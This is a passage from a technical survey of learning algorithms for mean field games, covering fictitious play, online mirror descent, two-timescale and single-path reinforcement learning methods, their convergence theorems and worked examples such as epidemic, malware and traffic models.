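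In a potential game, fictitious play resembles the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation. The best response maximises a linear approximation of the potential, and the average then takes a small step towards it. The 2015 proof works with costs, so its potential Φ should fall. Φ combines the cost of movement with the potential of the crowding costs. Each round satisfies

Φₖ₊₁ − Φₖ ≤ −aₖ/(C · k) + C/k²

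where C is a constant and aₖ ≥ 0 measures how far the best response is from the population's average behaviour. The first term is the gain from moving towards the best response, and the second bounds the error of the linear approximation.

The errors C/k² have a finite sum and Φ is bounded below, so the sum of aₖ/k is finite. But the sum of 1/k is infinite, so aₖ cannot stay above any positive level. Since aₖ also changes little from one round to the next, it must go to zero. Every limit point of the average behaviour is therefore a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the theorem does not guarantee that the whole sequence converges to one of them, but adding monotonicity does.

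The theorem covers games with a finite horizon in continuous time and space, where the crowd affects costs but not movement. The cost of movement is strongly convex, so the best response is unique and changes smoothly. The best responses themselves therefore converge, unlike in the epidemic.

### Online mirror descent

Fictitious play solves a full decision problem in every round. Online mirror descent only evaluates the current policy. For stationary games, Laurière and colleagues give the following version:

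1. Compute Q(s, a) for the current policy π, with the population fixed at its current distribution μ.
2. Add α · Q(s, a) to a running total y(s, a), where α is a step size.
3. Choose the new policy as the softmax of y.
4. Compute the stationary distribution of the new policy.

Step 1 solves one set of linear equations instead of searching for the best action in every state. The algorithm stores only the policy and the running total, and the policy that produces the current distribution is always available.

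The running total also avoids the bias of entropy regularisation. If one action is better by 0.1 in every round and α = 1, its lead in y reaches 5 after 50 rounds and the softmax chooses it more than 99% of the time. If two actions are equally good on average, their totals stay close and the policy keeps mixing them. In the left–right game with α = 1, a population that starts with 90% on the left moves to 80%, 69%, 60%, 55% and 53%. The step size α still matters because, near the even split, each round multiplies the error by 1 − α/2. If α is greater than 4, the method overshoots and moves away from the even split.

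An early convergence proof, *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017), covers monotone games with a finite horizon and no randomness in movement. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, allow random movement. They prove that the continuous-time version converges to the unique equilibrium of a strictly monotone game, again with a finite horizon and transitions that do not depend on μ. Their proof follows the Kullback–Leibler divergence H from the equilibrium policy π∗ to the current policy, averaged over the equilibrium distribution μ∗. This divergence is zero when the two policies agree wherever agents go. It changes according to

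dH/dt = [J(π; μ∗) − J(π∗; μ∗)] + D

The bracket cannot be positive, because π∗ is optimal against μ∗. D is the sum from the uniqueness proof, taken between the current path and the equilibrium path. Monotonicity makes D zero or negative. Since neither term is positive, the divergence never grows. In rock-paper-scissors, however, both terms are zero, so the policy circles the equilibrium at a constant divergence. The theorem assumes strict monotonicity, which rules this out.

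A weaker guarantee holds without monotonicity. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) shows that the average regret of continuous-time online mirror descent falls as 1/t in finite-horizon games. Regret is what an agent could have gained by using the best single policy throughout learning. Suppose a coordinator picks a random moment from the learning process and tells everyone to use the policy from that moment. An agent then gains almost nothing by committing in advance to a different policy. This is called a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it can exist even if the policies never settle.

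### When best responses are only approximate

Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best response. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (Elie, Pérolat and colleagues, 2019) gives two bounds on the exploitability of fictitious play after n rounds with such errors. Both bounds use ℓᵢ, the reward an agent loses in round i by using the learned response instead of the exact one.

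One bound contains the plain average of the ℓᵢ, so a constant error of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to it. But the bound also contains the average distance between the population distributions that the learned and exact responses produce. Reinforcement learning does not usually control this distance, because two policies with almost the same reward can send agents to very different places.

The other bound does not need this distance, but it contains the growing error term seen earlier with DEDA-FP, so the errors must shrink faster than 1/i. The learned responses must also change smoothly with the population. Elie and colleagues work out the requirement on the errors for a version of Q-learning whose error after N steps is proportional to 1/√N. For the error in round i to shrink as i^(−1.1), round 100 needs about 25,000 times as many steps as round 1.

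The bounds hold for strictly monotone finite-horizon games in which agents move without noise. They do not cover the paper's experiment, which is a stationary game with noise. In it, agents move around a circle, prefer some places to others, and avoid crowds. After 90 rounds with a deep reinforcement learning method, the learned distribution was close to the known solution of the average-reward version. This result shows that the method can work with imperfect responses, but a one-dimensional circle is an easy test.

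### Convergence without averaging

Policies are hard to average when neural networks represent them, because averaging the networks' weights does not average the policies. Averaging is unnecessary if the last policy itself converges, which is called last-iterate convergence. Perolat and colleagues' theorem guarantees this, but only in continuous time and for strictly monotone games.

*Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) proves last-iterate convergence for a method that runs in discrete steps, without requiring strict monotonicity. In each round, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the previous one. It then finds the equilibrium of this modified game, which becomes the reference for the next round. Cui and Koeppl's repeated use of a reference policy has the same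 form, but here monotonicity guarantees that the policies approach the set of equilibria. The theorem gives no rate, and it again assumes a finite horizon and transitions that do not depend on μ.

Each round still requires solving the modified game. Isobe and colleagues show that a regularised form of mirror descent does this quickly, multiplying the divergence from the solution by at most 1 − λη/2 per step, where η is the step size. With λ = η = 0.1, the divergence falls by a factor of 100 in about 920 steps, although the theorem may require a smaller η. In practice, they run a limited number of these steps before changing the reference policy. Their experiments support this combined method, but their two theorems do not cover it.

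Another way to stop the circling is to take a trial step, evaluate the policy there, and use that evaluation for the actual step. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) proves convergence for a method of this kind in monotone finite-horizon games. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) obtains an error of order 1/√T after T iterations with a different scheme, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many iterations. It also constructs a game on which the scheme converges no faster.

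### Averaging actions and following gradients

*Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026) changes fictitious play to average actions instead of distributions. If the best response is for everyone to move left in one round and right in the next, averaging the distributions puts half the agents on each side, while averaging the actions keeps the whole population in the middle.

Meynard proves that this version converges for potential games in which costs may depend on other agents' actions as well as their positions. The weights must have an infinite sum, so that the process can move as far as it needs to, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the errors stay bounded. The weights 1/(k + 1) satisfy both conditions. An agent's own cost must be convex in its position and action, but the crowd's effect need not be monotone. The result also allows common noise, though convergence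 then holds only in a weaker sense.

The same paper considers a planner who tries to minimise the potential by gradient descent, using only local information. The planner reaches an equilibrium of the game, which need not be the minimum of the potential. So an equilibrium can arise without any agents learning from one another.

Both results are for a finite horizon. Meynard notes that if costs are also strongly convex in an agent's position, the bounds no longer depend on the length of the game, which makes it possible to study an average-reward version.

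*Self-fictitious-play for Potential Monotone Ergodic Mean-field Games* (Bai, Laurière and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for average-reward stationary games. A single player keeps a running record of where it has been, treats this record as the population's distribution, and always acts optimally against it. In games that are both potential and monotone, with continuous movement on a torus, the process settles into a unique random steady state near the equilibrium. The remaining error is proportional to the square root of the rate at which the player updates its record, so reducing the error tenfold requires updating the record a hundred times more slowly.

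## Updating the policy and the population together

Repeated best response and fictitious play solve a whole decision problem in every round for a distribution μ that they then replace, so much of that work is wasted. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the error in the current μ changes rewards by 0.1. The Q-values for this μ can then differ from the equilibrium ones by up to 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10, however precisely one computes them. Reducing the numerical error from as much as 100 to below 10 takes 230 sweeps of the Bellman equation, and reducing it below 1 takes another 229. Those last 229 sweeps refine Q-values for a μ that the next round replaces.

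Online mirror descent avoids the optimisation but still requires the population to settle under each new policy. A single-loop method avoids both by taking one small step on the policy and one on the distribution in each iteration.

### The four steps

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, present what they believe is the first single-loop method for these games with a bound on the number of iterations. It starts from any policy π and distribution μ, and repeats four steps:

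1. Estimate the Q-function of the current policy π, with the population held at μ and the entropy bonus included.
2. Compute an improved policy π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1−ατ) · exp(α · Q(s, a)), where α is a step size and τ the temperature.
3. Mix in a little uniform play: π(a | s) ← (1 − η) · π̂(a | s) + η/|A|.
4. Move the population a fraction β of the way to its next distribution: μ ← (1 − β) · μ + β · Γ(μ, π).

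Step 2 is a form of proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method. It favours policies with high Q-values and high entropy, but penalises Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy, so the policy cannot move far at once. For example, suppose two actions have values 1 and 0, the current policy chooses each equally often, and τ = 1. The entropy-regularised best response takes the better action 73% of the time. One step with α = 0.1 raises the probability of that action from 50% to 52.5%. If the values stayed the same, further steps would bring it closer to 73%.

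Apart from the uniform mixing, the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of all past Q-function estimates, and each iteration multiplies the old weights by 1 − ατ. This is why Xie and colleagues call the method fictitious play. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, old estimates lose half their weight in about seven iterations, whereas in online mirror descent they keep their full weight.

Step 3 is included for the proof, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best response from the current policy. That divergence is infinite if the policy never takes an action that the best response uses. With five actions and η = 0.001, Step 3 gives every action a probability of at least 0.0002, so the divergence cannot exceed log 5,000, or about 8.5.

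Small steps converge in the left–right game at τ = 0.1, where repeated best response cycles. In this example, α = 1, β = 0.2 and there is no uniform mixing. The policy starts even, with 90% of agents on the left. The share on the left falls to 38%, rises to 53% and then settles at 50%. Near the end, the swings shrink by about 15% per iteration.

### Populations on a continuous space

If the state is a position or a bank balance, μ is a distribution over infinitely many states, and no table can hold it. Xie and colleagues replace it with a kernel mean embedding. A kernel k(x, s) measures how similar two states are, for example with a bell curve that equals 1 when x = s and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The embedding of a population is the function

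m(s) = average of k(x, s) over all agents' states x

For three agents at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bell curve of width 0.1, the embedding is about 0.59 at 0.25, where two agents are close by, and less than 0.01 at 0.6, where no agents are close by.

Step 4 works as before with embeddings, because averaging two of them gives the embedding of the mixed population. One can also estimate the distance between two embeddings from samples. Its square is the average similarity within the first population, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. With a universal kernel, such as the bell curve, different populations always have different embeddings. For finitely many states, one can choose the kernel so that the embedding is μ itself.

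The method needs rewards and transitions to change little when the embedding changes little, which rules out some games. For example, a population arranged in very fine stripes has almost the same embedding as an evenly spread one, but the two can give very different rewards if an agent's reward depends on the exact density at its own position, as in the four-room building used to test DEDA-FP.

### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

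The convergence theorem needs bounded rewards, finitely many actions, and a bounded and universal kernel. It also makes these assumptions:

- The regularised best response has Lipschitz constant d₁ as a function of μ. The distance between two policies is their average difference over the states that an agent visits at the equilibrium.
- The one-step update Γ(μ, π) has Lipschitz constant d₂ in the policy and d₃ in the distribution, and d₁ · d₂ + d₃ < 1. This is the contraction condition of Guo and colleagues again, now for the smoothed best response.
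- The states that an agent visits when it responds optimally to any μ are not too different from those it visits at the equilibrium. This is called concentrability. If an agent would spend 20% of its time in some state under one μ but only 1% at the equilibrium, the constant in this condition is at least 20.
- The distribution of those visits changes at most in proportion to μ.
- The mean squared error of the Q-estimates is at most ε² in every iteration. The average runs over states that the best response visits, including ones that the current policy may rarely reach.

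For a run of T iterations, the step sizes are constant, with α proportional to T^(−2/5), β to T^(−4/5) and η to 1/T. The average policy and the average distribution are then within a constant times

(1/√τ) · (√(log T) · T^(−1/5) + √ε)

of the regularised equilibrium.

Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a run of 100,000 iterations has α = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and T^(−1/5) = 0.1. The population's steps over the whole run add up to only ten full one-step updates. Halving the error takes 32 times as many iterations, and reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many. Halving the contribution of the Q-estimates requires an ε one quarter as large.

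A second theorem weakens the concentrability assumption by allowing the ratio between the two visit frequencies to be large in some states, as long as its mean square is bounded. The error bound then shrinks only as T^(−1/9), so halving it takes 512 times as many iterations. Both rates are upper bounds, so the method may do much better on a given game.

### Where the rate comes from

The proof follows two errors. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best response against the current μ to the current policy, averaged over states, and let D be the distance from μ to its equilibrium value. With constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, of which C₁ grows like log T,

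K_new ≤ (1 − τα) · K + C₁ · β + 2εα + C₂ · α² + 2η

D_new ≤ (1 − β · (1 − d₁d₂ − d₃)) · D + C₃ · β · √K_new

In the first line, the policy step removes a fraction τα of the gap to the best response. The best response also shifts as the population changes, which adds a term proportional to β. On average, K therefore settles at a level of order β/α + α + ε, which is small only if the population moves much more slowly than the policy.

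In the second line, contraction pulls the population towards the equilibrium, while the policy's remaining error pushes it away. The average of D is of order √K + 1/(βT), where the last term is what remains of the initial error. When the population updates more slowly, the policy can track it more easily, but the population takes longer to reach the equilibrium. The powers −2/5 and −4/5 balance these effects, and any other powers would make one of the terms larger.

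The constant C₁ also contains a term proportional to 1/τ, so the bound worsens faster than 1/√τ as the temperature τ falls. This makes it harder to choose a temperature high enough for convergence but low enough for accuracy.

The theorem bounds the average distance over the run, so at least half of the distributions must lie within twice that bound. It does not guarantee that the last policy is good, but stopping at a random iteration has a fair chance of giving a good answer. This helps when neural networks make averaging difficult.

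The contraction condition requires τ > ½ in the left–right game, so the theorem does not cover the run above that converged at τ = 0.1. It also does not cover the epidemic at any temperature, because zero infection is always a second fixed point.

### Letting the agents themselves move μ

In the 2020 version, the program computes μ. In *Learning While Playing in Mean-Field Games* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a real population does this instead. In each iteration, every agent acts with probability β and otherwise stays in its current state. In an infinite population, a fraction β therefore moves according to Γ and the rest stay where they are, which is the update in step 4. Sampling K agents is enough to estimate μ, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K.

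The same agents supply the data for step 1. Each active agent reports its state, action, reward and next state, and a standard estimator computes a Q-function from these reports. A method that needs a full best response could not work this way, because the agents only generate data for the policy they are following, and the population would change before they had tried others. The theorem, its assumptions and its rate are otherwise unchanged.

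With β = 0.0001, each agent acts only about ten times in 100,000 iterations, and it takes ten million agents to have 1,000 active in each iteration. For one estimator that Xie and colleagues mention, the squared error shrinks as 1/√N with N active agents. The final bound contains √ε, where ε is the estimation error, so halving that term takes 256 times as many agents.

The protocol also requires that agents be able to stay in their current state, as a firm can by postponing an investment. Patients cannot pause an illness, so in the epidemic example the protocol would describe a simulation better than a real population.

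### Fast and slow variables

The proof by Xie and colleagues relies on the two-timescale principle, which Vivek Borkar worked out in 1997. It applies when an algorithm updates two quantities that influence each other, using different step sizes. If the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one goes to zero, the slow quantity is almost constant while the fast one adjusts, and the fast one has almost settled by the time the slow one changes. One can then analyse them separately. As with Meynard's weights, each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The sequences 1/k and 1/k^0.6 satisfy both conditions, and after 10,000 iterations the first step size is about 40 times smaller than the second.

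Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, apply this to Q-learning. If μ is slow, the Q-table stays close to the optimal one for the current μ, and the population follows

dμ/dt = Γ(μ, BR(μ)) − μ

This is repeated best response with a one-step update and very small steps. Angiuli and colleagues assume that it converges to the same rest point from any starting point. Updating the policy and the population at different speeds therefore avoids solving each decision problem, but a further condition, such as contraction, is needed to rule out cycles.

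Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-field Games*, do the opposite: they update the policy slowly and the population quickly, so the population stays close to the stationary distribution of the current policy. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Each iteration moves θ in the direction that would raise one agent's reward if the population μ did not change. When θ and μ stop changing, the population is stationary and no small change in θ would help an agent. They call this a local equilibrium. It is a true equilibrium if, for example, the reward is concave in θ for every μ.

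Their proposition states that the method converges to a local equilibrium, but its conditions only ensure that the population tracks the policy. They don't prevent the policy from cycling. For example, in rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2, such gradient steps spiral away from the even mix. The proposition therefore needs a further assumption, and even then it gives no convergence rate.

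In their experiments, Subramanian and Mahajan simulate the population for 200 steps before every policy update. They avoid using two timescales because such methods are slow in practice and their step sizes are hard to tune. This is again a nested loop, but the inner loop now simulates the population instead of solving a decision problem.

### Equilibrium or social optimum

Both research groups also look for the social optimum, the policy that gives the highest reward when everyone adopts it. The difference from an equilibrium lies in what happens to μ when the policy changes. In an equilibrium, one agent changes its policy and μ stays the same. For the social optimum, everyone changes and μ moves too. By the chain rule,

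dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂μ) · (dμ/dθ)

An equilibrium makes the first term on the right zero, while a social optimum makes the whole sum zero.

In the epidemic with five activity levels, susceptible agents have a mean activity of 0.224 in the lasting-epidemic equilibrium. No single agent can gain by changing its own activity, so the first term is zero. The second term measures the harm that more activity does to others. If everyone became more active by 0.01, the infected share would rise from 10.6% to 14.4%, and the average reward would fall by about 0.15 per step.

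Subramanian and Mahajan compare the two solutions on a model of malware. Each of 1,000 computers has an infection level x between 0 and 1. If its owner does nothing, the next level is a random number between x and 1. A repair costs 0.5 and resets x to 0. Each step also costs (0.2 + m) · x, where m is the average level in the population, so an infection does more harm when other computers are infected too. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to repair once x reaches a threshold.

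Solving the Bellman equation for a continuous version of this model gives a threshold of about 0.49 in equilibrium and about 0.21 at the social optimum. The average infection level is 35% in equilibrium and 28% at the optimum, and the expected total cost falls from 3.89 to 3.76. In equilibrium, owners repair too late because they ignore the benefit to everyone else, although here this raises costs by only about 3%. Subramanian and Mahajan's learning methods came close to the exact solutions, with little variation across 100 runs of each. Their method for finding the social optimum changes θ slightly in two opposite directions, lets the population settle after each change, and compares the rewards.

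In the other example, 100 firms decide whether to invest in the quality of three products. Once a product's average quality in the market exceeds 0.4, further investment is only half as effective. No exact solution was available for comparison. Of 100 runs, 52 ended in one group of similar results and 42 in another, so the equilibrium the method finds depends on the starting point and chance.

Angiuli and colleagues proposed a simpler method that uses the same Q-learning algorithm for both solutions and chooses between them by changing only the update speeds. When μ is updated slowly, an agent optimises against an almost fixed population, which gives the equilibrium. When μ is updated quickly, the population reacts at once to any change in policy, which should give the social optimum.

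When the updates are exact and there is a single population distribution μ, the algorithm stops changing only where Q is optimal for μ and μ is stationary under the resulting policy. These are the conditions for an equilibrium, and they do not depend on the step sizes. Changing the step sizes can therefore decide whether the algorithm reaches an equilibrium, but it cannot turn that equilibrium into a social optimum.

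The later paper *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) confirms that more is necessary. It proves convergence for two separate algorithms, one for the game and one for the social optimum. The social-optimum algorithm keeps a distribution for every pair of a state s and an action a, describing a population in which everyone takes action a in state s and follows the current policy elsewhere. Q(s, a) then includes the effect of everyone making that choice. With ten states and five actions, this algorithm tracks 50 simulated agents and 50 distributions, while the one for the game needs only one of each. The proof covers exact updates first, then sampled ones, and finally updates of one table entry at a time. The accuracy of the result depends on how much the policy is smoothed.

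Experiments with the original algorithm use very different step sizes for the game and the social optimum. In *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?* (2024), the step sizes for the game are 0.02 for Q and 0.0001 for μ. For the social optimum, they are 0.0001 for Q and 0.5 for μ. With a step size of 0.5, each update puts half the weight of μ on the state the learning agent has just entered. This μ is far from a settled population, but it makes the agent's reward depend on its own moves, which may be how the algorithm can reach a solution other than the equilibrium with a single μ.

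The table compares the methods by what they do with the population when they evaluate a change of action or policy.

| Method | Faster variable | Population during the evaluation | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | policy | fixed | regularised equilibrium |
| Subramanian and Mahajan, game | population | fixed | local equilibrium |
| Angiuli and colleagues, game | Q-table | fixed | equilibrium |
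| Angiuli and colleagues, optimum | population | changes with the action | social optimum |

### Games in which following the crowd pays

All the guarantees so far need a contraction or assume directly that the slow variable settles. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games*, replace this with a condition on rewards, for games with an average-reward objective. Let μ^π be the stationary distribution under π. A game is fully herding if there is a constant ρ > 0 such that, for all policies π and π′,

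J(π′; μ^π′) − J(π; μ^π) ≥ ρ · [J(π′; μ^π) − J(π; μ^π)]

The bracket is what one agent gains by switching from π to π′ alone, and the left-hand side is what each agent gains if everyone switches. So whenever one agent would gain by switching alone, each agent gains at least ρ times as much when everyone switches.

The social optimum is therefore an equilibrium. If no joint switch can raise the reward, the left-hand side is never positive, so the bracket cannot be positive either. For small changes of a policy that uses every action, the condition must hold for a step and its opposite, so the two sides must be equal. The selfish gradient ∂J/∂θ is then proportional to the full gradient dJ/dθ. Agents who pursue their own reward also raise the common reward, and since that reward cannot rise forever, no contraction is needed to prevent cycling.

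In the simplest example, the reward is r = μ(s), so agents earn more where the population is larger, and transitions do not depend on μ. Here ρ = 2. There are two places, and an agent reaches the one it aims for with probability ¾. If everyone aims for the same place, the population splits 75–25 and the average reward is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. An even split is also an equilibrium, but its average reward is 0.5, the lowest possible. The theorem guarantees only some equilibrium, so it does not rule out the even split.

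Zeng and colleagues' algorithm is an actor-critic method that draws one sample per iteration. It updates the policy, the estimate of μ and the value estimates together, with the policy moving most slowly. All the step sizes shrink as 1/√k and differ only by constant factors. Each update uses a running average of recent gradients to keep noise in one estimate from spreading to the others.

In a fully herding game, the error of the best iterate, measured in the original game without an entropy bonus, shrinks as k^(−1/4), up to logarithms, so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations. For other games, one subtracts κ · ‖π − π′‖ from the right-hand side of the condition, with κ large enough for the condition to hold. The remaining error is then of order √κ. A large κ can easily push the error bound above 1, which makes it uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

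For every fixed policy, the method requires the map from the μ in the transition probabilities to the resulting stationary distribution to be a contraction. This holds automatically if P does not depend on μ, but it fails in the epidemic, where full activity has two stationary distributions. The combined loop of best response and population update need not be a contraction, so the game can have several equilibria.

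It also fails in one of the paper's examples. Agents earn 1 per step in a good state and leave it with probability ½. Agents in the bad state can try to move to the good one, and they succeed with probability g/(1 + g), where g is the share of agents already in the good state. If everyone tries to move, g = ⅓ and g = 0 are both stationary, the second because nobody can reach an empty good state. The example may satisfy the herding inequality at g = ⅓, but the convergence theorem does not apply to it.

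The last step of the proof has another problem. The main theorem shows that the policy gradient becomes small. Zeng and colleagues then conclude that the policy is nearly optimal against μ by assuming that the policy's Fisher information matrix is always positive definite. This is impossible for the softmax policies in the paper, because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. According to the paper, a discounted version doesn't need this assumption if agents explore enough, but it requires two sample paths instead of one.

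Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three random games with ten states and ten actions: a herding game, a game in which agents avoid crowds, and a game in which agents seek crowds but P depends on μ. They also tested it on a beach-bar game with five positions. The method converged faster than an earlier nested-loop algorithm in all four games, including those not known to be fully herding. With enough regularisation to guarantee contraction, the earlier algorithm did not reach the original equilibrium.

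The experiments on random games, however, measured the size of the policy gradient instead of exploitability. With softmax policies, the gradient also becomes tiny near any policy that almost never randomises, even a bad one, so a small gradient is weaker evidence of an equilibrium than a small exploitability.

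## Learning from agents inside the population

Many of the learning methods described so far need a simulator that accepts any population distribution. Guo and colleagues' GMF-Q, for example, can simulate what happens to an agent when 30% of the population is infected, and then when 60% is. An agent inside a real population cannot choose the infected share. It observes only its own state, action, reward and next state, which depend on what the population is doing at the time.

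The learner therefore has to work without being given μ. Its data come from one continuing path, so consecutive observations resemble each other. The population also changes whenever policies change, so older data no longer describe the current environment.

### What one agent's history reveals

In a stationary population where everyone follows π, each agent's state is a random draw from μ. If agents can get from any state to any other, the share of time that one agent spends in each state also approaches μ in the long run. An agent can therefore estimate the population from a record of its own visits. After each step, it moves its estimate μ̂ a little towards the state s′ it has just entered:

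μ̂ ← μ̂ + β · (e(s′) − μ̂)

Here e(s′) is the distribution that puts all its weight on s′. If β is 1/(t + 1) at step t, μ̂ is the plain average of all visits so far.

Correlation between steps slows learning from a single agent's path. In the lasting epidemic with 10.6% infected, 1,000 steps of one agent's path contain only about ten illnesses. The estimated infected share is typically off by 4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 1,000 independent observations. A single path needs about 16,000 steps to get the error down to 1 point. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025), which studies games where a leader acts first and a large population responds, describes the effect on convergence rates as only an extra logarithmic factor, though its proof uses independent samples for simplicity.

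The agent's path must also mix, meaning that its starting point eventually stops mattering. If the policy is to stay put, the agent never leaves its first state, and an estimate based on its visits places the whole population there. If movement is periodic, as in the earlier two-state example, the agent's visit frequencies approach 50–50 even though the population never settles. Visit frequencies estimate the stationary distribution, which describes the current population only if it has settled. The agent must also explore, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

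An agent's record represents the population only if everyone else behaves as the agent does. An agent that isolates while everyone else goes out would record almost no illness in the middle of an epidemic. Methods that use a single agent therefore assume that everyone follows its current policy, and they are best understood as a way to train the agent before it joins a real population.

### One path and an estimated transition matrix

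Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path*, call their method Sandbox learning for this reason. The agent counts its moves between states. If it has left state i N(i) times, and N(i, j) of those moves led to j, it estimates the transition probability under its current policy as

P̂(i, j) = (N(i, j) + 1/S) / (N(i) + 1)

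With 25 states and nine departures from i, three of them to j, the estimate is 3.04/10 = 0.304. The added 1/S gives a small positive probability to moves the agent has never seen.

At every step, the agent makes three updates:

- It corrects its Q-table with an ordinary Q-learning step.
- It moves its policy part of the way towards a softmax of the Q-table, with some random exploration mixed in.
- It moves μ̂ part of the way towards the distribution that P̂ would produce from μ̂ one step later.

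The method estimates transitions instead of visit frequencies, so it does not need to assume that a population settles under every policy. Zaman and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in congestion games, where a policy of always moving to a neighbouring place can make the movement periodic.

The method divides learning into episodes to limit how fast the environment shifts, but the path continues without a reset between them. In step t of an episode, the step sizes for the policy and for μ̂ are proportional to 1/t^ζ, with ζ greater than 1. With ζ = 5, the first step accounts for 96% of the episode's total step size, so the agent spends the rest of the episode learning in an almost constant environment. From one episode to the next, the step sizes for μ̂ shrink faster than those for the policy, as the two-timescale principle requires.

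The convergence theorem assumes the contraction condition d₁ · d₂ + d₃ < 1 for the softmax best response. It also assumes that, for every μ on a finite grid of distributions, some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. This second condition is weaker than requiring every policy to mix. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2) episodes of ε^(−2) steps each, or ε^(−4) steps in total, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps.

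In a test with a crowd on a 5 × 5 grid, the estimates converged after 300 episodes of 50,000 steps, or 15 million in total. Crowding had a mild effect on rewards, since they would fall by only 12.5% in the four most attractive cells if the whole population spread evenly over them. The method also converged when agents could leave three corner cells but never return to them. This violates the theorem's assumption, but the agent soon left those cells and learned from the rest of the grid.

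The term "oracle-free" is narrower than it sounds. The agent computes μ̂ from its own path, but the environment must then produce the next state and reward as if the population were at μ̂. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022) object in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* that the algorithm still manipulates the population. With real drivers, this would mean forcing them into a particular configuration.

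### Learning both parts from the same steps

Zhang, Chen and Di (2024), in *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games*, use the record of visits directly. In their method, QM iteration, each observed step updates both the Q-table and μ̂, at comparable speeds. Rewards depend on a copy of μ̂ that stays fixed for T steps and is then replaced by the current estimate.

The off-policy version keeps the agent's behaviour fixed during these T steps and runs Q-learning. The Q-table learns a best response to the fixed copy, while μ̂ learns the distribution that the old behaviour produces. Each is learned from the other's previous value, so the method in effect runs two separate sequences of repeated best response on the same data.

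The on-policy version uses SARSA, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with the value of the action the agent takes next. The agent's behaviour changes along with the Q-table, so μ̂ follows the updated policy and T steps approximate one full round of repeated best response.

For both versions, the theorem gives a root-mean-square error of ε in μ̂ after about ε^(−2) steps, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that repeated best response is a contraction, that the agent's path mixes at a uniform rate under every policy, and that the agent spends at least a fraction λ of its steps on each state-action pair.

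These assumptions and the added smoothness conditions exclude most games of interest. The off-policy version uses a greedy policy, which only takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the other actions get no visits. Its transitions must also change smoothly with the Q-table, but a greedy policy changes abruptly when two actions tie. As stated, this smoothness condition therefore holds only if actions don't affect where agents go.

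The on-policy version allows a softmax but limits how steeply it responds to Q-values. Its Lipschitz constant can be at most λ(1 − γ)²/(2Rσ), where R is the largest reward and σ, which is at least 1, grows as mixing slows. With ten states and five actions, λ is at most 0.02. For γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is at most 0.0001, which requires a temperature of about 7,000. Since Q-values cannot exceed 10 in this game, the policy is practically uniform.

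The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. One uses a ring road with 50 positions and 50 speeds, where cars slow down in dense traffic. The other uses the road network of Sioux Falls, with 74 one-way roads and a link that returns cars to the start when they arrive. On average over ten runs, both versions performed about as well as repeated best response with full knowledge of the game.

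The agent doesn't need to be told about the traffic, but it needs rewards calculated at μ̂. A driver on a real road receives rewards that depend on the actual traffic, so the method requires either the reward formula or a simulator that accepts μ̂. *Graphon Mean Field Games with a Representative Player* (2024) uses the same two updates for populations in which agents' labels determine how strongly they affect one another, and it keeps separate Q-values for each label.

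### Letting the agents form the population

Yardim and colleagues let the algorithm control only the policies of N agents. The agents never need to estimate μ, because the actual crowd already determines their rewards and transitions. Each round has two parts:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed and estimate Q-functions with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects a value estimate using the observed reward and the estimate at the next step. They wait several steps between corrections.
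2. They update the policy in each state s by choosing the action probabilities u that maximise

Σ u(a) · Q(s, a) + h(u) − ‖u − π(s)‖² / (2η)

Here h is a regulariser such as entropy, and the last term penalises departures from the current policy. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, the current policy picks each half the time, and η = 0.1. If we ignore h, the update raises the probability of the better action to 55%.

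Waiting reduces correlation and gives the population time to settle. In the lasting epidemic, the correlation between an agent's health now and later falls by about 11% per step, so every 19 extra steps of waiting reduce it tenfold. The waiting time therefore needs to grow only as log(1/ε). The number of rounds also grows as log(1/ε), and each round needs about ε^(−2) TD corrections, so the total is ε^(−2) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The final policy is within ε plus a constant times 1/√N of the regularised equilibrium.

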